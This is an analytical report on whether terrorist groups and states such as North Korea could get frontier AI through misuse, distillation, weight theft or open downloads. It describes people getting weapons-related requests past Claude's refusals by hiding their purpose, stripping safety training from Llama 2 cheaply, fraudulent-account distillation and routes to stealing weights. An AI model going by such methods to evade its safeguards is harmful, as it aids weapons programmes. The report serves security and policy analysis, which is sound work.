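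The test is good evidence that the safeguards were weak at the time, but much poorer evidence of how much the chatbots contributed, because the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience. They did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search, a gap that Anthropic raised and GAO accepted. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the answers contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps and a date that did not match the event. OpenAI later ran the same requests through its newer model GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, but nobody outside the company has checked that result for the GAO report.

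A weapons group in northern Yemen attempted harder engineering. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and Countering Misuse of AI* (September 2026) that the group used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, in place of human programmers. Anthropic did not name the group, but Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* notes that the details point to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls the area.

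The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of over 2,000 kilometres and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026) describes how the group ran several copies of Claude at once, one to write code, one to do research and one to review the code, while humans assigned the tasks. Claude refused many requests, but the group got some through by hiding what the software was for. Anthropic found no evidence of a working weapon. The group did test-fire a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and asked Claude within hours why it had failed.

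Claude seems to have done the work of some skilled programmers here, which is a bigger contribution than answering questions. But the group already had people who could build and launch a rocket, and the test failed even with the software.

AI companies have some power over customers like these because they can close accounts, but Boko Haram's trained users reportedly moved to other accounts. Anthropic banned the Yemeni group's accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude. None of this brought any of them closer to training a frontier model. A unit in a solar-powered room can pay for subscriptions, but repeating Grok 4's training in five months would require a cluster that draws about 130 megawatts.

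### North Korea's researchers, chips and money

Unlike any terrorist group, North Korea can train specialists from school age, assign them to a project and keep them there for decades. But it publishes very little AI research. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* counted 161 papers from 2017 to 2023 that might involve AI, which put the country 145th out of 160. China published about 860,000.

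The count is a crude measure of skill. It leaves out North Korea's domestic journals and any secret work, and it includes some papers that use only general statistical methods. 38 North looked closely at two of the papers. In one, researchers used a small neural network to control motors for industrial robots. In the other, researchers improved software that reads printed Chinese characters. Work like this is useful, but it doesn't give engineers practice running thousands of chips together.

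North Korea does have very good programmers. A team from Kim Chaek University of Technology came eighth in the 2019 world finals of the main programming contest for universities. The university is also one of the three institutions that 38 North found most active in foreign collaborations. The state's hackers have broken into banks and cryptocurrency exchanges around the world. Thousands of North Koreans also work remotely for foreign companies under false names, mainly to earn money for the regime. If some of them got jobs at companies that train AI models, they could learn unpublished details about how to do it.

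There is little evidence about North Korea's access to AI chips. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) reports that state agencies were ordering top-end graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, and bringing them in through the Chinese provinces of Liaoning and Jilin. The buyers were mostly agencies that oversee hacking or military research, and some were willing to pay tens of thousands of dollars per chip. The report relies on one unnamed source in China and gives no quantities. A few hundred chips would be enough to run or adapt existing models, but training a frontier model takes hundreds of times as many.

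Money is a smaller problem. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimates that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, most of it in a single theft from the exchange Bybit. Two and a half years of thefts on that scale would cover the $5 billion cost of a 100,000-chip data centre. The regime would have less than that to spend, because money launderers take a share and it also has to pay for imports and its missile programme. It would also pay more than the usual price for smuggled chips.

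Powering a large cluster would strain North Korea's electricity supply but would not be impossible. The South Korean government estimates that the North generates roughly 25 terawatt-hours a year, an average of less than 3 gigawatts. A cluster drawing 130 megawatts would take nearly 5% of that, in a country with frequent power cuts. A dictatorship can give one site priority over other users, though foreign satellites might detect a new power station or a brightly lit building in a dark district.

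The regime's best chance of closing these gaps is help from abroad. About 70 of the papers in 38 North's count had Chinese co-authors, even though the UN Security Council banned scientific cooperation with North Korea in 2016. Some of this work may have begun before the ban, and 38 North found no sign that it had direct military uses. North Korea's 2024 treaty with Russia also lists AI as a field for cooperation. But Russia depends on smugglers for some of its own advanced technology, and China has too few good chips for its own companies. Either country could train North Korean engineers more easily than it could give them a frontier computing cluster.

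### The nuclear precedent

North Korea's nuclear programme is evidence that the country can carry out a long and difficult technical project. The Soviet Union began training North Korean nuclear scientists in the 1950s and supplied a research reactor in the 1960s. A larger reactor, which could produce plutonium for weapons, started up in 1986. In the 1990s the country got uranium-enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and the programme continued through a famine. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, but a test in 2017 was probably over a hundred times as powerful.

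North Korea built nuclear weapons, so a poor, isolated state can master a very difficult technology if its leaders want it badly enough. But it took about four decades to get from its first reactor to its first test, and it had two advantages that an AI project would lack. It has its own uranium ore, whereas it can't make frontier AI chips and would have to keep importing new ones as the old ones wore out or fell behind. Also, a bomb built to a 1945 design can still destroy a city, so a state that gets one sixty years late still has a nuclear deterrent.

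Building an AI later than others matters more for some goals than for others. A regime that wants to defeat the leading systems needs an AI that can compete with them, but one that wants to threaten a city with a new disease may need only a fixed level of ability. A superintelligence that has fallen behind the leading systems could still be enough for that, just as an old bomb is still dangerous.

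### Can AI replace the missing experts?

This evidence on human skill could soon be out of date if AI does the skilled work. The Yemeni group already used Claude instead of programmers, and one former Boko Haram commander told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" while AI "gives you accuracy". Training a model should be easier to hand over to AI than building a rocket, because nearly all the work happens on computers. An agent can write the code, start a small training run, read the results and try again.

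If agents become good at this, followers would probably gain more than leaders, because followers can copy published methods, which mostly takes engineering, while leaders need original ideas, which may be harder to automate. Nobody has a method for building a superintelligence yet, but if a leading company found one and the details leaked, capable agents might let a few dozen people do work that now takes DeepSeek about 200.

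Safeguards would probably do little to prevent this. A company can train its model to refuse requests about explosives, but a request to fix a stalled training run looks the same whether it comes from a start-up or a front company for North Korea. The provider would have to identify the customer, and both Boko Haram and the Yemeni group managed to use Claude for some time.

An AI adviser cannot supply chips, however. It can help a team use them more efficiently and explain why a training run failed, but the next attempt still requires computing power. Expertise is therefore likely to become easy for outsiders to get before large clusters do. That makes obtaining a finished model more attractive to them than training one, since a group that has the weights needs neither the 200 engineers nor the 100,000 chips that produced them.

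## Getting a model someone else trained: open release, copying and theft

Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it once trained. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be downloaded in less than a day over a 100-megabit connection.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 of them, and 16 would leave room for the text the model is working on. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 16 chips costs about $23,000 a month, which many terrorist groups could pay. By comparison, the chip time for training Grok 4 cost about $490 million.

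### Downloading an open-weight model

The easiest model to get is one whose developer has published the weights. Anthropic closed the accounts of the Yemeni weapons group, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot close its users' accounts or see what they ask. NTIA, a US government agency that reviewed open-weight models in 2024, notes that misuse is harder to monitor when people run a model themselves than when they send requests to a company. It also says that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand to take them down has some effect. But 16 chips draw only about 20 kilowatts, so a group that owned them could run them in a workshop instead.

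Retraining an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests is cheap. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

A developer can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and their small models still did poorly on the filtered biology topics after a good deal of retraining meant to restore that knowledge. But the models could use the missing facts when someone supplied them with the question.

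Removing the refusals gives a group only the abilities the model already has. To add new ones, the group needs expert training material and some computing power. A small customer could rent 200 H100s for a month, which would provide about a sixteenth of the computation used to train DeepSeek V3. That is plenty for specialising a model in one field, but far too little to turn today's open models into a superintelligence. This route would lead to one only if somebody published a superintelligence, or a model that could build one with modest computing power.

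### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a company keeps a model's weights secret, customers can use the model's answers to make a partial copy. In *distillation*, the copier sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The strong model can also grade the weaker model's answers or generate problems to train it on. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

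In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's skills through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

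The reported numbers then grew quickly. According to Lawfare, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reports that Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July. The periods overlap, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

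OpenAI has made similar complaints. In February it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to Just Security. On 30 September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The NSA, CISA and FBI backed the companies that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

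The agencies' account is partly inconsistent. They date DeepSeek's copying for V3 and R1 to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and list GPT-5 among the sources. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after both models had come out, so it could only have helped with later versions. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports that China denies the accusations and says US companies have distilled Chinese models. The accusers also have a commercial interest, and a count of exchanges does not show how much ability passed from one model to another.

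Distillation from 151 million exchanges can improve a model that already reads, writes and programs well, but a rough calculation suggests the copier still needs such a model to start with. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, those exchanges contain about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek V3 trained on nearly 50 times as much text.

A terrorist group could start with a downloaded model and train it on a stronger model's answers. If we guess that each exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 150,000 exchanges would contain 300 million tokens and cost $4,500 at $15 per million. The group would learn little about weapons from a model that refuses such questions, but it could still copy general skills like programming. Anthropic warns that the resulting copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

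The greater danger is probably that someone else copies a model and gives the result away. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a closed model, to train Kimi K3. Moonshot published K3's weights. If the agencies are right, anyone who downloads K3 gets some of Claude's skill without having to open fraudulent accounts.

Distillation only works if the copier can get the model's answers. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting the most capable models, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that once AI can do AI research, a model's value will come increasingly from the work it does inside the company that built it. A company with a superintelligence might therefore never sell access to it. An outsider would then have to steal the weights, or the answers the model gave to the company's own staff.

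### Theft and RAND's five levels

The standard reference on theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 kinds of attack that could help a thief reach a model's weights, including stolen passwords, bribed employees, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 against real targets. RAND also defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

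| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | More than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff computers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disloyal employees | Staff use the weights only through software that resists copying |
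| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a network with no outside connection |

The SL4 measure works because the file is so large. A terabyte takes more than 11 days to send over a line limited to one megabyte a second, which gives the defenders time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and a serious nuisance to legitimate users.

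On this scale, SL3 should keep out a terrorist group but probably not North Korea. RAND cites a claim that the regime spends roughly $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. North Korea's record of thefts puts it closer to the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

AI companies do not generally publish which of RAND's security levels they meet. When Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard for its models in May 2025, it said the standard should stop most would-be thieves, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company from that claim. The standard therefore roughly covers the outside attackers in SL3 but not all the insiders. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels to set security goals for future models, which is different from claiming to have met them.

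Nobody appears to have reached SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that it was "currently not possible". Thiergart and colleagues, who drew on security staff from several AI companies, want to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

A disloyal employee could spare a terrorist group most of the hacking needed to steal a model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. In both, the source was apparently someone with permission to use the model. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model.

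According to a 1995 US Senate staff report, an Aum Shinrikyo member who worked for Mitsubishi Heavy Industries helped others get into the company's Hiroshima compound, where they copied restricted files.

The experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders were a major risk but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a model could not be secure unless access was limited to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

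A theft might also go unnoticed. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even if a company discovers a theft, getting the model back would be of little use, because the thief could keep other copies. Barnett points out that there is no known way to prove that someone has deleted every copy. Training leaves many copies on different machines, so even an honest developer would struggle to show that none remained.

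### What a stolen copy is worth

The amount of work a thief can get from stolen weights depends on how many chips the thief has. Suppose the weights fill a terabyte, so running one copy takes 16 H100s, and each copy can work on 50 tasks at once. The actual number of tasks varies widely with the model and the length of the tasks. Suppose also that the thief has 1,000 chips and the laboratory has the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, the amount OpenAI rented at the end of 2025.

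| | Thief | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents | 1,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Copies of the model | 62 | about 106,000 |
| Tasks at once | 3,100 | 5.3 million |

The laboratory would not use all its chips this way, because it also has to train new models and serve customers. If it used only a tenth of them to run its own copies, it would still have about 170 times the thief's capacity. The ratio does not depend on the guess of 50 tasks, as long as both sides run the same model equally well.

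That would be hopeless in a contest that depends on how much thinking each side can do, such as a race to find flaws in the world's software. But 3,100 tireless experts would be a huge staff for designing one weapon, and the thief could rent the chips for about $1.4 million a month. Sixteen chips and 50 experts might be enough if the model were good enough and the plan needed little laboratory work.

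Someone who steals a model does not get the team that made it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that the know-how behind a model usually cannot be isolated in one file, because it is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads. Without that know-how, the thief is left with the version they stole, and a year later the laboratory will probably have a better one.

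A stolen AI model that can do AI research could supply some of the missing know-how. Barnett worries that a group could quickly find more efficient training methods just by running such a model. But 1,000 H100s would need about 40 years to repeat Grok 4's training, so the new methods would have to be about 100 times as efficient to cut that to less than five months.

A thief may not be able to trust a stolen model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could publicly claim to have built backdoors into their weights, whether or not they have. A thief would then have to wonder whether the model had been secretly trained to serve its maker.

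### Terrorists first, or superpowers too?

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their weights against well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated employees, but not to attempt security that would stop a superpower. They think the higher standard is implausible and would do more harm than good. Meeting it could take years, and many of the people who build the models would fail to get a security clearance. They write that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals. Forcing them out would send their skills abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that these measures would make sabotage between the great powers more likely to escalate.

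The advice follows from their view that threats can restrain a superpower but not a terrorist group.

They count "small pariah states" among the rogue actors who must not get such models, but they recommend security designed for terrorists and insiders. A company that followed this advice literally could keep out a group like Boko Haram, but it would probably not stop a state like North Korea from stealing its model weights.

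A superpower could also steal a model and pass it on. It might arm an ally, or a corrupt official might sell a copy, much as A. Q. Khan's network sold nuclear technology. A state seems unlikely to give away a superintelligence deliberately, since doing so could make it a target, but it could also lose the file by accident.

Something similar has happened with hacking tools. The US National Security Agency developed a way into Windows computers, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. According to the US and British governments, North Korean hackers used it a month later in the WannaCry attack, which RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The agency had some of the best security in the world, yet its tool reached a much weaker state. Every country that held a stolen superintelligence would need to protect it, and the thief might guard it less carefully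 than its maker.

This objection is a better argument for stronger security than for ignoring terrorists until that security exists. SL3 costs less than SL5, and SL5 includes it. The disagreement is over whether to start on SL5 now. Thiergart and colleagues argue that companies must, because secure buildings and chips take years to design. They want laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further and proposes a national programme to reach it. Neither proposal removes the problem of staff who would fail a security clearance, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

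### The dispute over open release

Security doesn't help once the developer has published a model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues think publishing a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower, because any terrorist group could download the published model. They propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any AI as capable as an expert virologist.

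Supporters of open release argue, among other things, that it allows outside scrutiny. Researchers who have the weights can study what happens inside a model and repeat one another's experiments, which they cannot do properly through a commercial service. They can also find dangerous flaws that the developer missed or would prefer to keep quiet.

Another argument for open release is that if only a few companies and governments hold the best models, they can decide who uses them and on what terms. A government could cut off a rival country, and a company could raise its prices or drop customers it dislikes. Someone who has already downloaded the weights could keep using the model anyway.

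Open models can also help defenders. A hospital can use one to check its software for security flaws without sending patient records to another company, and a poor country can adapt one to its own needs. In 2024, when models could do much less than they can today, NTIA recommended that the US government monitor open models for risks but not yet restrict them.

The main argument against open release is that nobody can undo it. A company can quickly change or shut down a commercial service that turns out to help people make weapons, but thousands of people may already have copies of a published model by the time anyone discovers the same problem. The developer can publish a safer version, but a terrorist has no reason to switch to it. Testing before release reduces this danger, though testers can miss abilities that users later find or add by retraining.

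A developer could get much of the benefit of outside scrutiny by letting selected researchers work with the weights on its secure machines. That would not satisfy people worried about concentrated power, because the developer would still choose the researchers. Their worry grows as models become more capable, and so does the damage a single malicious user could do. Most of today's open models have clear benefits, and there is little evidence of catastrophic harm from them. But if a developer published the weights of a superintelligence, any group with a few dozen chips could run a copy, and the release could not be undone.

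## How the gap between leaders and followers changes over time

A hostile group that can neither steal nor download the model it wants could wait, because the price of any given ability keeps falling. Training a program to classify a standard collection of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to explain why new abilities appear first in the richest developers' models and then spread.

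### The access effect and the performance effect

Two kinds of progress lower the price. Chips perform more operations per dollar, and better methods get more out of each operation. In simplified notation, Pilz and colleagues write

performance = A(H(dollars)),

where H converts dollars into operations and A converts operations into performance. Both improve over time.

Over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach, so more people can afford to train a model that reaches it (the *access effect*). The same budget also buys a better model, for the largest investors as well as for everyone else (the *performance effect*).

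Pilz and colleagues imagine a giant company, a medium-sized one and a private individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some ability X. As efficiency improves, the giant company is the first to train one. Later the medium-sized company can afford to do the same, and eventually so can the individual. By then the giant company's latest model can do much more than X.

Dangerous abilities should mostly follow the same path, with some exceptions. According to Pilz and colleagues, the protein-predicting program AlphaFold needed only about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly as much as the phone-sized language model described earlier. A specialised tool of that size could help someone design a weapon, and its first owner would not need to be rich.

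Both effects show up in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 142. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published in January 2026, took 45% more computation and scored 148. That matched OpenAI's o3, the top model in the index in May 2025, but by January OpenAI had a model that scored 154. The best open model was about five points behind the top model in May and six in January. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the gap may not have changed.

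### How long a small cluster would have to wait

A group that already owns its chips gains only from better methods. If a capability needs C(0) FLOP today and methods become g times as efficient each year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C(0) / g^t.

A group with 1,000 H100s can get about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP from them in a year, a fortieth of the Grok 4 estimate. The group can fit the training into a year once g^t reaches 40. If g is 3, that takes log 40 ÷ log 3, or about 3.4 years.

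| Efficiency gain per year | Wait until 1,000 H100s are enough | Growth in leaders' training compute by then | Leaders' compute relative to the group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.4 years | 220 times | about 9,000 times |
| 6 times | 2.1 years | 27 times | about 1,100 times |
| 60 times | 0.9 years | 4 times | about 170 times |

Training would then take another year. Renting the chips for that year would cost about $17.5 million at $2 per chip-hour, which a sanctioned state and a few criminal networks could afford.

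The last two columns assume that leaders increase their training compute fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it grows four to five times a year. With fourfold growth, the 220 in the top row would fall to about 105. Growth may also slow. OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the total chip supply, partly by taking a larger share of it, and they can do that for only a few more years. After that, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

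The biggest assumption behind the waiting times is that new methods reach the group as soon as someone invents them. If they arrive a year late, every wait in the table is a year longer. Leading companies have become more secretive about their methods. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost none about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues write that methods now spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs and outsiders who make the same discovery. Chinese companies still publish a good deal, though, which probably shortens the delay.

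The calculation also favours the group by assuming that it is as skilled as xAI, that its run works the first time and that new methods help a small run as much as a large one. But it works against the group by assuming that it never buys better chips. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. In the top row, a group that bought its chips at the last moment would wait about 2.7 years instead of 3.4.

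### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

Barnett gives the range of 3 to 60 times a year, citing Ho and colleagues (2024), Ho (2026) and a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher. The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things.

The threefold rate comes from studying how accurately language models predict text. This measures the initial training cleanly but leaves out most of what developers do afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on what very fast technological progress would mean, also uses 3 for the initial training. It then multiplies this by another 3 for later improvements such as better prompting and the use of tools, based on an informal estimate by Anthropic, which gives 9. The sixfold rate in the table is just a middle value between 3 and 9.

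The sixtyfold rate instead measures the fall in the computation needed to match an earlier model's test scores. It includes everything that makes catching up easier, such as better training data and the answers of stronger models. This is arguably the better measure for a hostile follower, who wants an ability that already exists and doesn't care whose ideas made it easier to reproduce. But it is also easier to distort, because a developer can prepare a small model for well-known tests without making it equally good at other work.

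Progress in one real case was even faster than in the bottom row. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 in Epoch AI's index less than seven months after Grok 4 came out, using about 1/86 as much computation, by estimate. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could supply the computation used for Kimi K2.5 in under six months.

This suggests that Grok 4 used more computing power than its level of performance required. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later, scored higher, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it labels its estimates for both models speculative. If GPT-5 is the target, 1,000 H100s fall short by a factor of about five instead of 40, and the waits shrink to about 18 months, 11 months and 5 months. A newcomer with exactly 1,000 chips would probably do worse than Moonshot, which had experienced engineers and much more computing power than its final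 training run needed, and which may have learned from other companies' models.

Nobody knows what C(0) would be for a superintelligence. Suppose the first one takes 1,000 times Grok 4's computation. The same cluster could then train an equivalent about ten years later at a threefold annual rate, six years later at a sixfold rate and two and a half years later at a sixtyfold rate. Ten-year extrapolations of AI trends are unreliable, but the calculation shows that the rate matters more than the exact size of the first model. At a sixtyfold rate, a first model that takes 60 times as much computation to train delays the follower by only one more year.

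### A fixed danger spreads even when the leaders pull away

In the formula, the date when a follower reaches a fixed level of ability depends on the follower's chips and on how fast methods improve, not on the leaders' computing power. A leader that multiplies its training compute by 220 gets a much better model but doesn't delay the follower. If the leader's larger experiments produce better methods and those methods leak, the follower reaches that level sooner.

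The leaders can therefore be further ahead than ever while more and more people become able to cause a particular kind of catastrophe. In the top row of the table, the group reaches the level of Grok 4 when the leaders are training with about 9,000 times as much computation. Grok 4 is not known to enable a catastrophe. But if a later model can guide a small team through making a pandemic virus, that ability will become cheaper on a similar schedule, whatever the leaders have built in the meantime.

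How much the leaders gain from their extra ability depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves little room for improvement, and small developers have caught up. Designing a lethal pathogen could also have a ceiling, because once a disease is deadly enough for a terrorist's purposes, more design skill adds nothing the terrorist needs. Other tasks are contests, where even a slight advantage over the opponent matters. Share trading is one example, and finding software flaws before an enemy does is at least partly another. In a contest, a follower whose model only matches the leaders' previous best may achieve very little.

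For tasks with a ceiling, the relative gap gives little reassurance in the long run. Leaders do have some time between discovering a dangerous ability and its reaching someone who would abuse it, which may or may not be enough for defence.

### The lag in 2026

Several organisations have measured the lag between leaders and followers by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index. That is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and about seven points, so *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

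The newest figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each important open model, Raschka counted the days between a public closed model first reaching the same score and the open model's weights coming out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, since no better open model had come out. Other major open models have been two to six months behind at release, with no clear trend since 2024. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

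All of these measurements count from a model's public release. The company may have used the model internally for months by then, so the true lag behind the leaders' best systems may be longer. Developers of open models can also prepare their models for the public tests, which makes the models look closer to the leaders than they are.

General scores can hide large differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. That skill doesn't matter much for security, but hacking does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured hacking ability separately.

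AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. On one called The Last Ones, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so these results do not show how well either model would do against a guarded target.

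DeepSeek V4-Pro was also cheaper to use than Claude Opus 4.5, which had performed similarly on the short tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at list prices, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump in hacking skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Early evidence suggests they may take longer. That July, the US standards agency NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test that included building working attacks from known software flaws. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). On Raschka's general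 measure, K3 was only about three months behind.

### Who the close followers are

The laboratories that keep up this well have substantial backing. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese news report, cites a finding by the analysis firm RedMonk that nearly all the largest and best open models of 2026 come from China. The Chinese state backs Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the maker of GLM, through measures that include a fund of about $8 billion. Even a company as rich as Amazon was nearly six months behind when it released Ergo, the leading American open model in Raschka's comparison, so we cannot infer from a lag of four months how soon North Korea could train a model of its own.

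A terrorist group can download Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same day as everyone else. As long as Chinese laboratories keep releasing their best models for download, even the least capable group is only a few months behind the public frontier, provided it has enough chips to run them. How far behind it is depends almost entirely on whether and when others release their models.

Those decisions may change. Meta published its Llama models but kept their successor, Muse Spark, closed. @IT also reports that developers are taking longer to publish weights after they announce a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. If the best laboratories stopped publishing, outsiders would keep the models they already had, but to get better ones they would have to steal them, distill them or, much more slowly, train their own. The lag for a terrorist group could then jump from months to years without any change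 in the technology.

### Would automated research widen the gap?

All these lags arose while humans still directed most AI research. If AI takes over that work, a lag of a few months could mean a much larger gap in capability. At the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a follower four months behind would lack what now takes over three years to develop.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. Whether a project gets one depends on how long its lead is compared with the transition to superintelligence. If the transition takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together. If it takes days, a project that is a few months ahead could finish before its nearest rival has begun. The United States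 had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and still did not gain that kind of dominance, but nuclear weapons could not help design better ones, as an AI system might.

Some evidence suggests that AI research is becoming more automated. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The company defined this index itself and used its own models to make the ratings. Automating a large share of the work can also produce a much smaller gain in speed than the share suggests. If the 26% were a share of working time and that work took no time, while everything else continued at the same pace, research would go only about 35% faster.

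The growth rates behind these figures are nevertheless high. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that companies' computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of it can run about ten times as many copies of a model of fixed ability as the year before. If both trends continue until AI does as much research as all human scientists, AI research effort would then grow at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%.

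Good ideas become harder to find, so more research effort does not always accelerate progress. Suppose a discovery makes AI researchers twice as efficient, so a company can run twice as many of them. If the next doubling in efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last one, it arrives sooner, and each one after that may arrive sooner still. If it takes more than twice as much work, progress slows despite the larger workforce. Nobody has measured well how much more work each doubling takes at leading companies. A shortage of chips for experiments could slow progress further.

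Where automation does speed up research, it should favour the leaders at first. They will have the best automated researcher and the most chips, both for running copies of it and for experiments. They can also keep the resulting methods secret, in which case the main assumption behind the waiting times in the table would no longer hold.

Theft could reverse part of that. Someone who copies an automated researcher starts with one as good as its owner's and could use it to find better training methods, as Barnett fears. The thief would then fall behind again, because they would have far fewer copies at work, unless the owner slowed down. Pilz and colleagues note that the gap could narrow if leading developers put safety ahead of new abilities. For example, a company might spend six months testing a new system before using it for research, which would give a reckless thief that time to catch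 up.

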